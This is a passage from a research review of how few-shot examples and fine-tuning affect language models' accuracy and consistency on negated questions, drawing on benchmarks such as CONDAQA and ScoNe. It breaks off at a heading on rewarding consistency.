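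Claude Sonnet 5 made almost no mistakes on Bao and colleagues' rules with eight nested negations, yet it repeated its original answer on about 40% of Yoon and colleagues' negated questions. A general inability to process "not" can't explain both results. Bao and colleagues' prompts stated exactly what "not" meant, and the model worked through the rules before it answered. Yoon and colleagues asked odd questions with no explanation, and perhaps didn't let the model reason first. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The high scores also come from synthetic rules of a single size.

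Bao and colleagues tried several remedies on the weaker models under the well-founded reading. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's score rose from 59% to 82% when it was told to state the value of each proposition before answering, and to 95% when it translated the rules for a solver. Fine-tuning another small model, Gemma 3 4B, on solver-checked reasoning raised its score from 18 to 40 out of 44 when the rules were worded as in training. On the same problems in an abstract wording it hadn't trained on, its score fell from 30 to 28.

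## What few-shot examples change

Putting a few solved examples in the prompt is a remedy that takes less compute than further training, but the examples can help only through what the model learns from them. It may learn the inference or something much simpler.

### What an example can convey

A solved example shows the form an answer should take. Suppose a model gives the same yes/no answer to every question and its negation, and phrases one reply in five so that the marking script can't read it. Its accuracy is 40% and its consistency is 0%. If examples ending in a plain "Yes" or "No" made every reply readable but changed nothing else, accuracy would rise to 50% and consistency would stay at 0%.

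Examples also show how common each answer is. On *CONDAQA*'s test questions, always answering "No" gives 47.75% accuracy and 1.35% consistency. A model that merely learns to favour "No" can therefore gain accuracy with almost no gain in consistency.

If the examples share a cue, the model can copy that too. When every example with "not" in the question has the answer "No", the rule "not means No" fits them all. That rule scores 80% on the window family but never gets the whole family right. Examples are more useful when they show a written-out procedure that works for every version of a question, such as answering the plain question and then switching to the other option.

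Researchers disagree about how much models learn from the answers in few-shot examples. *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) describes a 2022 study by Min and colleagues in which the correctness of those answers mattered little. If so, the models were learning the form of the task from the examples more than the inference. But Yoo and colleagues found in the same year that correct answers do matter, and that how much they matter depends on the model's size and the instructions.

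### Cues in a prompt and cues in training

In 2022, "few-shot" could also mean training on a handful of examples, which does change the model's weights. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) trained RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) this way in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* They worded each task as a sentence with a gap for the model to fill, and tested whether training on so few examples would keep it from learning superficial cues.

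One of Kavumba and colleagues' tasks, COPA, gives a statement and asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect. To find questions with cues, they shuffled the words in the answer options and noted which questions most of their models could still answer.

| Training examples | Accuracy with cues | Accuracy without cues | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0% | 55.7% | 78.1% |
| 32 | 82.4% | 53.5% | 77.1% |
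| 100 | 87.9% | 54.2% | 81.7% |

Going from 8 to 100 examples raised overall accuracy by 3.6 points, and all of the gain came from questions with cues. On questions without cues, the model stayed close to the 50% it would get by guessing. Some of the difference between the two groups may reflect difficulty, since the questions "without cues" are those that most models failed when the words were shuffled.

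That objection doesn't apply to HANS, a test written to expose reliance on one cue, word overlap between two sentences. After training on 16 examples per label from MNLI, another inference dataset, the model scored 98.7% on pairs where the overlap coincided with entailment and 7.4% on pairs where it didn't. For instance, it classified "The doctor advised the president" as following from "The president advised the doctor".

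A few examples in a prompt seem much less likely than training data to teach a model to rely on cues. Weber and colleagues gave LLaMA and Alpaca models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, examples from ordinary datasets that contain cues and then from datasets built to avoid them. The switch made little difference to their scores on the harder datasets, whereas the same switch in training data made a large difference to RoBERTa's. Prompted models may still use cues they learned in pretraining.

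Weber and colleagues then tried 1,536 combinations of model and prompt on 600 inference questions. Accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%. The instruction that came with the test question mattered most. Using five examples instead of two, or balancing their labels, brought small gains that were not statistically significant. Giving every example the same label lowered the accuracy of the larger models.

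They also measured agreement between pairs of set-ups with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, on questions the model got right in at least one of the two. Even instructions with similar accuracy often led to different answers, so two prompts can score equally well while getting different questions right.

### CONDAQA with and without examples

*CONDAQA* is the clearest test of how few-shot examples affect accuracy and consistency together, although the models it tested date from 2022 or earlier. It has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages, which together contain over 200 different negating words and phrases. Crowd workers edited each passage in three ways, by paraphrasing the negation, changing its scope and removing it. One paraphrase replaced "not homogeneous" with "heterogeneous", and one scope edit changed a ban on both selling alcohol and carrying it outside the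 home to a ban only on selling it.

The workers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implies and answered them for all four passages. For instance, whether a resident could legally take wine to a friend's house depends on which version of the ban applies. The scope edits changed the answer for 70.6% of the questions, and removing the negation changed it for 77.7%.

GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, received eight or nine examples in the prompt. UnifiedQA-v2, a smaller question-answering model, was trained on about as many, which changed its weights.

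| Model | Help | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 43.72% | 1.28% |
| GPT-3 | Examples in the prompt | 52.42% | 5.22% |
| InstructGPT | None | 54.00% | 16.32% |
| InstructGPT | Examples in the prompt | 60.88% | 20.30% |
| InstructGPT | Examples with reasoning | 66.28% | 27.28% |
| UnifiedQA-v2 3B | None | 69.41% | 34.91% |
| UnifiedQA-v2 3B | Training on a few examples | 61.14% | 22.52% |
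| UnifiedQA-v2 3B | Full training | 73.26% | 42.18% |
| People | | 91.94% | 81.58% |

Few-shot examples raised both accuracy and consistency for GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but consistency rose by less. InstructGPT gained 6.9 points of accuracy and 4.0 points of consistency. Part of this difference comes from how consistency is scored. If a model's errors on the four passages were independent, the same gain in accuracy would raise consistency from about 8.5% to 13.7%, or by 5.2 points. InstructGPT's actual gain in consistency was slightly smaller than that.

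Even with examples, GPT-3 did worse than a trained baseline that was given the question and the negating word but no passage. The baseline scored 56.79% accuracy and 14.89% consistency. Much of GPT-3's gain over its zero-shot result may come from learning which answers the test accepts.

Examples with a chain of thought worked differently. They raised InstructGPT's consistency by a further 7.0 points, compared with about 5.6 expected from the gain in accuracy. The results for pairs, each made of the original passage and one edited version, show where the improvement came from:

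| InstructGPT's help | Reworded | Scope changed | Negation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.54% | 29.87% | 27.81% |
| Examples | 63.92% | 36.40% | 33.98% |
| Examples with reasoning | 64.27% | 45.08% | 44.91% |

Plain examples helped most when the edit only reworded the negation. Adding reasoning to the examples changed the score for those edits by less than half a point, but raised the scores for the other two kinds of edit by 8.7 and 10.9 points. So the reasoning helped mainly on pairs where the answer usually changes, as one would expect if it made the model take more account of the negation.

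Training UnifiedQA on a few examples lowered both measures, while full training raised both above the zero-shot level. The fully trained model still repeated its original answer too often. Among questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, it was right after 91.03% of the scope edits that did not change the correct answer, but only 63.23% of those that did.

In these results, consistency lags behind accuracy but does not fall as accuracy rises. Examples can also make a prompted model about as consistent as a fine-tuned one. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) reports this for paraphrases, comparing a GPT-3 model given 36 examples with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on thousands. But paraphrasing keeps the answer the same, whereas negation can change it, so this result is little evidence of consistency under negation.

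### When the instruction is negated

A prompt can also negate the task instead of the question. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) changed instructions such as "Generate the correct answer" to "Generate the incorrect answer". They used 300 questions from each of nine datasets and, under the negated instruction, counted any wrong option as correct.

Larger versions of GPT-3 and OPT, an open model family, did better with the original instructions and worse with the negated ones, and the average of the two stayed near 50%. A model that ignored the negation and gave the same answer under both instructions would also average about 50%.

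An average of 50% doesn't prove that a model behaves this way, since guessing between two options gives the same average. The opposite trends in the two scores are better evidence, because guessing wouldn't raise one while lowering the other.

Adding two, four or eight solved examples to the prompt helped the 66-billion-parameter OPT model only in particular cases. Among the methods compared with people, only the largest GPT-3 with examples did clearly better than 50% on average, and only in question answering. Three 13-year-olds who did part of the test beat the best method by 31.3 points. Fine-tuning on negated instructions improved scores on those instructions but lowered scores on the original ones by about as much.

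The models from that test are now several generations old. The instructions were also unusual, and asking a model to "generate the incorrect answer" goes against its training. The test is better evidence of how well models follow instructions than of how well they reason with negated facts.

### Higher accuracy, worse on scope

*ScoNe* (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023), a test of negation scope, comes closest to showing an outright fall in consistency. It uses inferences such as "if a cowboy did not fall off a horse, he did not fall off a racehorse". Without the negation, the inference fails, because he may have fallen off some other kind of horse.

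Each family has six versions with up to two negations. A negation reverses the right answer only if it applies to the fall. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the "not" doesn't apply to the fall, so the answer stays the same. Two negations that both apply to the fall cancel out. A model that ignores every negation gets four of the six versions right, so it has about 67% accuracy and 0% consistency.

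She and colleagues tested a later version of InstructGPT with several prompts and reported accuracy separately for each version of the question. We can use these figures to calculate limits on the model's consistency. The most useful comparison is between the version with one negation that applies to the fall and the version with one that doesn't. Both contain a "not" but need different answers, so a model can't get both right just by spotting the word. If a model gets x% of one version and y% of the other right, it gets both right in at least x + y − 100% of the pairs, and at most the smaller of x% and y%. The last two columns give those limits.

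| Prompt | Overall accuracy, without and with examples | Both right, without examples | Both right, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assume that … Is it then definitely true that …?" | 64% → 77% | 52–62% | 47–51% |
| "Is it true that if …, then …?" | 65% → 66% | 36–52% | 19–34% |
| "If …, then …. Is this true?" | 70% → 69% | 52–66% | 26–36% |
| Statement and question, then "Yes, No, or Maybe?" | 60% → 63% | 14–44% | 2–36% |
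| Reasoning before the answer | 73% → 82% | 40–52% | 66–69% |

With the first two prompts, accuracy rose but consistency on the pairs that test scope fell. The second prompt raised accuracy by only one point, and the fall in consistency with the first may be as small as one point, which rounding could explain. Still, the first prompt raised accuracy by 13 points without improving consistency on these pairs.

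The results for each type of sentence show how this happened. With the first prompt, examples raised accuracy from 69% to 98% on sentences without negation and from 51% to 83% on those where two negations cancel. Accuracy dropped from 62% to 51% on sentences where exactly one negation applied to the fall. The model had come to behave more like one that ignores negation, which gives the right answer on four of the six versions.

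Consistency over the full family of six may have moved the other way. If errors on the six versions were independent, consistency would have risen from about 6% to 15% with the first prompt and fallen from about 6% to 5% with the second. They are unlikely to be independent, because ignoring a negation helps on some versions and hurts on others. Whether consistency fell therefore depends on which versions make up a family.

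Few-shot examples that included reasoning improved consistency on the pairs from at most 52% to at least 66%. Accuracy was still only 43% on cases with one negation that applied to the fall and another that didn't.

The dataset is learnable, since DeBERTa, a much smaller model, answered every version correctly after fine-tuning that included *ScoNe*'s own training examples. InstructGPT also did well on a more natural task, finishing short stories such as one about a pupil who is, or is not, a fan of learning maths. Its endings fitted the story 92% of the time without examples and 95% with four. *ScoNe* concludes that the model can handle negation in text closer to what it was trained on. This task may also be easier, though, because a story has many acceptable endings.

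### Examples that write out the steps

Reasoning examples can be tailored to negation. In *Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models*, Rezaei and Reformat (2023) asked InstructGPT questions such as what *cannot* be a curved yellow fruit, to which "apple" is a good answer and "banana" is not. They compared five ordinary solved examples with five that first answered the question without the negation, then explained what the negation excludes, and then answered the negated question.

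| Prompt | Plain questions | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 88.7% | 78.7% |
| Examples with reasoning | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The reasoning examples for plain questions left out the explanation of negation. Accuracy on these questions fell by 0.6 points, only about two answers out of 300, which Rezaei and Reformat attribute to the reasoning. Accuracy on negated questions rose by far more. About seven points of that gain came from working through the plain question, three from explaining the negation, and the rest from asking the model to check its answers afterwards.

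If each plain answer had a negated partner, these scores would put consistency between 67% and 79% with ordinary examples, and between 78% and 88% with examples that included reasoning. Consistency therefore very probably rose, though Rezaei and Reformat scored answers separately rather than in pairs. They also chose ten kinds of question on which the model had done badly with negation, and counted an answer as correct if human judges thought it "sometimes" made sense, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

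These examples follow the same two steps as the prompts that helped older models on NeQA, so the model was again applying a method that people had worked out.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary examples look less helpful in newer studies, though mostly for small models. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models from around 2024 on simple logic questions about shapes. One question is whether, if every triangle is green, every green figure must be a triangle. The negated form is whether there can be a green figure that is not a triangle. The prompts had six examples, three answered "yes" and three answered "no".

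| Model | Plain, no examples | Plain, six examples | Negated, no examples | Negated, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 68.8% | 63.3% | 70.1% | 52.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 67.9% | 53.7% | 63.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.8% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 40.4% | 56.5% | 27.8% | 54.0% |

Few-shot examples generally lowered accuracy. Phi-3 Mini lost 14 points on plain questions and gained 9 on negated ones, which seems to reflect a change in which answer it favoured more than in how well it reasoned. StableLM gained the most, but only rose from well below chance to slightly above it. Learning to reply with a plain "yes" or "no" could account for much of that gain.

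The published scores don't show whether few-shot examples made the models more or less consistent. Phi-3 Mini, for example, could have answered both forms correctly for 32% to 64% of the questions without examples, and for 27% to 54% with them.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether examples teach a model to find a negation and its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", for instance, the negating word is "not" and its scope is the rest of the sentence after it. Given ten solved examples and no instruction, Qwen3-4B found the negating word in 64.3% of new sentences, about the same as a simple baseline (64.7%).

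For scope, its accuracy depended on how it had to answer:

| Form of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy out the words in the scope | 76.0% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 69.8% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 32.6% |
| Mark each token with 0 or 1 | 0.0% |

Anyone who can bracket the scope correctly can also name its last word, so scoring 69.8% on bracketing and 32.6% on naming the last word is clearly inconsistent. But the examples for the last-word task may have left the rule unclear. A single word at the end of a sentence is compatible with many rules, and the model had no instruction specifying which one was meant.

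Yanaka and Yamamoto also looked for what the models had learned from the examples. They averaged parts of a model's internal state over many prompts for the same task, then inserted the average as the model processed a new sentence without examples. They used only sentences the model had got right with examples. For finding the negating word, this restored up to about 80% of Qwen3-4B's correct answers. For finding the negation's scope, the words it applies to, it restored between 0% and 50% across Qwen3-4B and the older GPT-J. The models therefore seem to form a reusable summary of how to find the negating word more easily than of how to find its scope. But scope answers often run to several words, which alone could make them harder to restore.

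Models can also give stable but logically inconsistent answers outside reasoning tests. *CAPE* (2025), a study of how models answer personality questionnaires, found that in-context learning made answers more stable. Models gave similar answers to similar statements, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", but often failed to give opposite answers to statements about distrusting people and trusting what they say. These questions have no correct answers, so the result concerns coherence rather than accuracy.

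There is little evidence on whether few-shot examples help the leading models of 2026. *CONDAQA* and *ScoNe* remain in use as negation tests, for example in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026). But Gu and Chen tested mainly without examples, and Yoon and colleagues changed only the negation in their prompts. Models that now write out their reasoning unasked may gain less from examples that show them how, but testing this would require running the same model families with and without examples.

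### Warnings and expert roles

A simpler idea is to warn the model about negation. Barreto and Jana (2025) tried this in *This is not a Disimprovement*, using the true-or-false sentences of García-Ferrero and colleagues. One prompt reminded the model to pay attention to words like "not", "no" and "never". Others warned it about misleading sentences or told it that it was an expert in language or negation.

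The largest gains were on sentences made false by an unrelated word rather than by "not", such as one about a "use" being a document. The table shows the effect of the reminder about negating words.

| Model | All sentences, before and after | Unrelated-word sentences, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 2B | 57.8% → 60.3% | 7.2% → 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9% → 66.3% | 19.3% → 30.0% |
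| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 53.6% → 50.0% | 4.4% → 16.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% → 50.0% | 86.3% → 89.2% |
| FLAN-T5 Base | 50.8% → 50.8% | 90.5% → 77.4% |

Granite improved both on the unrelated-word sentences and overall. The two Qwen models improved on the unrelated-word sentences but not overall, so they must have got worse on others. This would happen if the reminder simply made them answer "False" more often. GPT-2's scores are another reason for caution, since a model that answered "False" to nearly everything would do very well on the unrelated-word sentences and still get about half of a balanced test right.

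The largest overall gain from any prompt was 3.2 points, for Granite with the warning about misleading sentences. Telling Qwen2.5 14B that it was a linguistic expert lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. The position of the warning also mattered for some models. Qwen1.5 7B scored 60.4% with the warning before the question and 62.6% with it after.

Rewording the question can have a larger effect, as Hasan and colleagues found with "incorrect" and "not correct", but a user who doesn't control the wording can't rely on this. Barreto and Jana used warnings that would work with any wording, but they reported only accuracy, so it isn't known whether the warnings made answers about the same fact more consistent.

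## What fine-tuning changes

What a model learns from fine-tuning depends on the questions in its training set. Most fine-tuning uses single questions from the benchmark task. Some researchers instead train on related questions together, such as a question and its negation. If the model gives both the same answer, one is wrong, and training corrects the error.

### Training on true-or-false sentences

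The true-or-false sentences of García-Ferrero and colleagues suit a study of ordinary task training because there are enough to train on. A program built all 381,300 from WordNet, a database of word meanings and the relations between them, and about two thirds contain a negation. The program also made a false version of each fact by substituting an unrelated word. For example, it turned the fact that bills are part of birds into "Bills are commonly part of human bodies." Negation makes the facts false and the false versions true.

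The table shows accuracy on each kind of sentence. The headings apply to all sentences except the 5% about antonyms, which follow a different scheme. Here a fact counts as coherent only if the answers about it and its false version are consistent with each other.

| Model | Affirmative, true | Affirmative, false | Negated, false | Negated, true | All | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-xxl | 96.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 99.8% | 50.3% | 0.0% |
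| Flan-T5-xxl | 86.1% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 6.2% | 66.1% | 0.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 83.1% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 2.6% | 57.8% | 0.2% |
| Flan-T5-xxl after task training | 96.5% | 96.1% | 86.7% | 98.0% | 94.1% | 51.8% |
| Vicuna 13B after task training | 92.7% | 98.1% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 95.7% | 81.2% |

T5-xxl answered "True" to almost everything. Flan-T5-xxl, an improved version of T5 with further training on a mixture of other tasks, could tell true affirmative sentences from false ones, but it answered "False" to nearly every negated sentence. It did the same with antonyms, so the unrelated words weren't the cause. It got only 22% to 26% of true negated sentences about antonyms right, such as "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context", compared with 98% of the negated sentences about synonyms, which are false.

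García-Ferrero and colleagues then trained Flan-T5-xxl and Vicuna on 268,505 of the sentences and tested them on facts that weren't in the training set. Both models now got more than 94% right. Vicuna's accuracy was only 1.6 points higher than Flan-T5's, but its coherence was 29 points higher. One wrong answer is enough to make a fact incoherent, so Vicuna's mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer facts.

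Both models also did better than two native speakers, who agreed with the answer key on 91% and 89% of a sample of 220 sentences. Some of the models' lead probably comes from learning how the program builds its sentences, which include oddities such as "A letter is commonly part of a mail".

### Whether the training taught negation

García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna again on selected parts of the data to find out what it had learned. Verbal negation attaches to the verb ("is not", "is never"), and non-verbal negation to something else ("in no context"). Clausal negation applies to a whole clause.

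| Training sentences | Affirmative | Verbal negation | Non-verbal negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| Affirmative only | 95.7% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Negated only | 4.5% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Affirmative and verbal | 95.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% |
| Affirmative and clausal | 95.8% | 95.8% | 34.6% |
| Affirmative and non-verbal | 95.8% | 94.9% | 95.6% |

After training on affirmative sentences only, Vicuna answered negated sentences as if the negation weren't there. When trained on negated sentences only, it made the opposite mistake, treating affirmative sentences as negated. In both cases, the model could ignore the word "not" and still get every training example right, because it never saw the same sentence with and without it.

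García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that exposure to negation doesn't lead a model to generalise about it, but their results are more mixed. Training on verbal or clausal negation carried over poorly to non-verbal negation, but training on non-verbal negation carried over almost perfectly to every other kind. The failures also vary oddly in size. Models scored nearly the same on verbal and clausal sentences in every test, which suggests that the two groups largely overlap, yet they scored 79.5% on non-verbal negation after training on one group and 34.6% after training on the other.

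They also trained Vicuna on one type of relation at a time, such as synonyms or parts, and none of these versions did well on all the other types. The antonym sentences were a particular obstacle because their template alone determines the answer. The two words in a sentence name different things whether they are antonyms, like expenditure and income, or unrelated, like wood and income. A model trained only on antonyms can therefore learn to ignore the facts, and a model trained on other relations will have learned labels that are wrong for antonyms. The poor transfer is good evidence that the models learned the regularities of each template, although a person who saw only the antonym sentences might do the same.

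### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

A model that does well on its training questions may have memorised the answers, learned to solve the problems, or both. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure each with puzzles about an island where everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose that Mia says "Leo is a knave" and Leo says "We are both knaves". A knight couldn't call himself a knave, so Leo is a knave, and because his statement is false, Mia is a knight. If Leo instead says "At least one of us is a knave", then Leo is the knight and Mia is the knave.

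Xie and colleagues made small changes of this kind to each puzzle and calculated a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change)

The share in brackets is the conditional score used for negated questions. Multiplied out, the memorisation score equals accuracy on the original puzzles minus consistency. The two can differ without any memorising. A model that has never seen the puzzles would score 25% if it solved half of the originals and half of the changed versions, with success on one independent of success on the other. Xie and colleagues therefore compared scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones.

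Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini separately on knights-and-knaves puzzles with two to eight people, mostly using 1,000 puzzles per size. GPT-4o-mini came close to 100% accuracy on its training puzzles at the easier sizes. Memorisation scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, and reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people. Changing a statement lowered accuracy more than changing names or the order of statements. When puzzles said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the models solved almost none, as would be expected if they overlooked the new definition.

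However, the same training improved performance on new puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, trained on five-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, gained 24 to 40 percentage points on puzzles of every size from two to eight people. Memorised five-person answers wouldn't help with an eight-person puzzle. Training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles brought accuracy to about 90% on puzzles with four or five people.

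The memorisation score rose during training even though solved puzzles became more likely to be solved again after a change. This can happen because accuracy also rises. If a model solves 20% of its training puzzles and fails 90% of those after a change, its score is 18%. If it later solves all its training puzzles and fails 50% after a change, its score is 50%, but the share of puzzles it solves both before and after a change has risen from 2% to 50%.

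Xie and colleagues offer two more signs that the models learned to reason. Training still helped when up to half of the answers were wrong, which would be strange if the models only stored answers. A simple classifier could also tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones using Llama-3-8B's internal state, and was much more accurate after fine-tuning. This sign is weaker because they scored the classifier on the same statements they used to fit it. The experiments are strong evidence that answer-only training can teach something general about these puzzles, but all the new puzzles came from the same generator, so the evidence doesn't extend to other kinds of logic problems.

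### Puzzles from a different generator

In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues trained eight small models on 100,000 problems that need at most three steps of reasoning. For example, it follows from "Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid" and "Alice is not timid" that Alice is judgmental. They then tested the models on problems from different generators, the rules-first and answers-first ones that Zhang and colleagues had used with BERT. The table shows accuracy on three-step problems for six of the eight models and for OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no training on the task.

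| Model | Same generator | Rules first | Answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.4% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 90.0% | 78.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.4% | 93.2% | 85.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| o3-mini, not fine-tuned | 98.0% | 98.8% | 98.4% |

The smaller fine-tuned models did considerably worse on the other two generators, but Ministral 8B lost at most about one point, and Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing on the answers-first problems. Ariyani and colleagues overstate the drop when they write that all the fine-tuned models did considerably worse.

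Llama 3.1 8B still depended on the order of the facts. In the rules-first and answers-first problems, simple facts such as "Alice is not timid" always come at the end. When Ariyani and colleagues moved them to the beginning, which leaves the logic unchanged, accuracy fell by up to 14 points. Repeating some of the premises also lowered accuracy. A good score on a second generator therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work on the new problems.

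Adding repeated premises to the training data made the model less sensitive to them, and varying the position of the simple facts made it less sensitive to their position. But varying the position also lowered accuracy on three-step answers-first problems. Ariyani and colleagues expect that fixing one sensitivity at a time will leave others in place. Their models answered immediately, and the researchers acknowledge that written reasoning might give more robust results.

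Training on bare answers can also make a model worse at reasoning step by step. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematical questions, mostly without worked solutions. All three models then solved fewer GSM8K problems with a chain of thought, and Llama generally lost the most. Its written steps also tended to influence its answers less, since cutting the steps short changed the answer less often. Lobo and colleagues didn't test reworded or negated questions, so the effect on consistency is unknown.

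### Training on opposite questions

If a model ignores "not" because nothing in its training penalises this, an obvious remedy is to add questions that do. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, generated such questions automatically by replacing words in existing questions with their opposites, or adding or removing a negation, and switching the answer to match. For example, if the sun appears larger from Mercury than from Earth, then it appears smaller from Earth. They also chained causes together. If a tsunami makes wood moister and moister wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering.

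They also added a penalty for treating the two questions differently:

penalty = |log P(right answer to the question) − log P(right answer to its opposite)|

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on one question and 30% on the other, the penalty is log 3, or about 1.1. If it gives the right answer 30% on both, the penalty is zero. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by being equally wrong on both questions, and only the ordinary training objective pushes it towards the right answers.

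Asai and Hajishirzi tested this on RoBERTa with three datasets. WIQA covers causes and effects, QuaRel covers comparisons such as the one about the sun, and the HotpotQA questions compare two people or things. In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy (for HotpotQA, a score that gives partial credit). The second is incoherence, the share of cases in which the model's answers broke the logical rules.

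| Dataset | Ordinary training | With added questions | With added questions and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA | 77.5%, 12.0% | 78.3%, 6.0% | 78.5%, 5.8% |
| QuaRel | 80.0%, 19.2% | 84.7%, 13.3% | 85.0%, 10.3% |
| HotpotQA | 75.5%, 65.2% | 78.0%, 6.3% | 76.9%, 7.2% |

On HotpotQA, RoBERTa was fairly accurate after ordinary training but broke the consistency rules in 65.2% of cases. For instance, it gave the same answer when asked who has more and who has less "scope of profession". The added questions cut this rate to 6.3% and also raised the accuracy score. The penalty contributed much less than the questions, and on HotpotQA it made both figures slightly worse.

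To check whether any extra data would have the same effect, Asai and Hajishirzi also trained on questions changed only by replacing words with synonyms. This did not reduce violations on WIQA's development questions (12.3%, compared with 12.0% for ordinary training). On QuaRel it cut violations from 19.2% to 14.5%, nearly as far as the opposite questions did (13.5%), so part of the QuaRel gain may come from more varied wording. The tests also used the same kinds of opposites as the training, so a model could learn these particular reversals without getting better at others.

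Contrastive estimation and the objective that Yoon and colleagues designed for negation also train on related questions.

### Negation before the task

Writing opposite questions requires a labelled dataset, but Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used ordinary Wikipedia text to train BERT and RoBERTa on two exercises before fine-tuning them on a task. In the polarity exercise, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. In the continuation exercise, it reads two sentences and predicts whether the second follows the first or has had its meaning reversed. For example, "It didn't display any images" follows "The computer screen stayed blank", but "It displayed some images" doesn't.

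Each model was trained on up to a million of these sentence pairs, then fine-tuned on *CONDAQA*. The table shows the effect of the continuation exercise, which generally worked better.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the exercise | Consistency, without and with the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4% → 47.8% | 3.4% → 3.6% |
| BERT-large | 48.5% → 51.9% | 3.6% → 11.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% → 57.3% | 2.4% → 17.6% |
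| RoBERTa-large | 64.9% → 68.0% | 29.6% → 34.0% |

RoBERTa-base gained a lot, but without the extra training it had hardly learned the task and did little better than a model that always answers "No". The extra training seems to have helped it begin to learn. RoBERTa-large had already learned the task, so its smaller gain is better evidence about negation. Its consistency rose by 4.4 points, but its higher accuracy alone would have raised consistency by about 3.6 points if its errors on the four passages were independent.

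The exercises used only "not", "n't" and "never", a small part of the negating words in *CONDAQA*, so the benefit wasn't limited to those words. But the models then trained on *CONDAQA* itself, which covers many other negating words.

Rezaei and Blanco also tested the models on sentences such as "A beagle is not a type of …", where any word except the usual one counts as correct. Errors fell sharply, in one case from 22.3% to 2.4%. As they point out, a model that fills the gap at random would do just as well, so this result is only a basic check.

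### Shuffled facts and irrelevant facts

Paraphrasing or reordering a problem doesn't change its answer, so training examples are easy to produce this way. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) calls two descriptions of a problem symmetric if they mean the same thing. Its method, MEND, shuffles the sentences of each training question and inserts irrelevant ones, but keeps the answer. The problems are small calculations, such as finding c when a = 3, b = 5 and c = a + b.

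They compared MEND with plain fine-tuning and with a method that varies the worked solutions instead of the questions. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B when the facts come in the order the solution needs, in random order and in reverse.

| Training | In order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| Varied solutions | 79.6% | 44.1% | 32.9% |
| MEND | 80.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% |

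After plain fine-tuning, the model had largely learned to work through the facts in the order given, a shortcut that works well when the facts are sorted. MEND removed nearly all of the resulting difference in accuracy between orders. Yao and colleagues measure consistency by how much accuracy varies between orders, which doesn't show whether the model solves the same problems each time. If the different orders use the same problems, their scores for each level of difficulty imply that the model solved both the ordered and reversed versions of at most 38% of problems with plain fine-tuning and at least 67% with MEND.

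MEND lowered the accuracy of the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on the hardest problems with the facts in order, from 23.0% with plain training to 11.5%. Shuffling the facts in training also covers the reversed order, so the reversed-order test doesn't present an unfamiliar kind of problem. There is better evidence of generalisation in the tests with up to 40 irrelevant facts, where MEND stayed ahead of plain training after training with at most four. None of these changes to the problems affects the right answer, so the results don't show whether MEND would help a model that ignores negation.

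### Rewarding consistency

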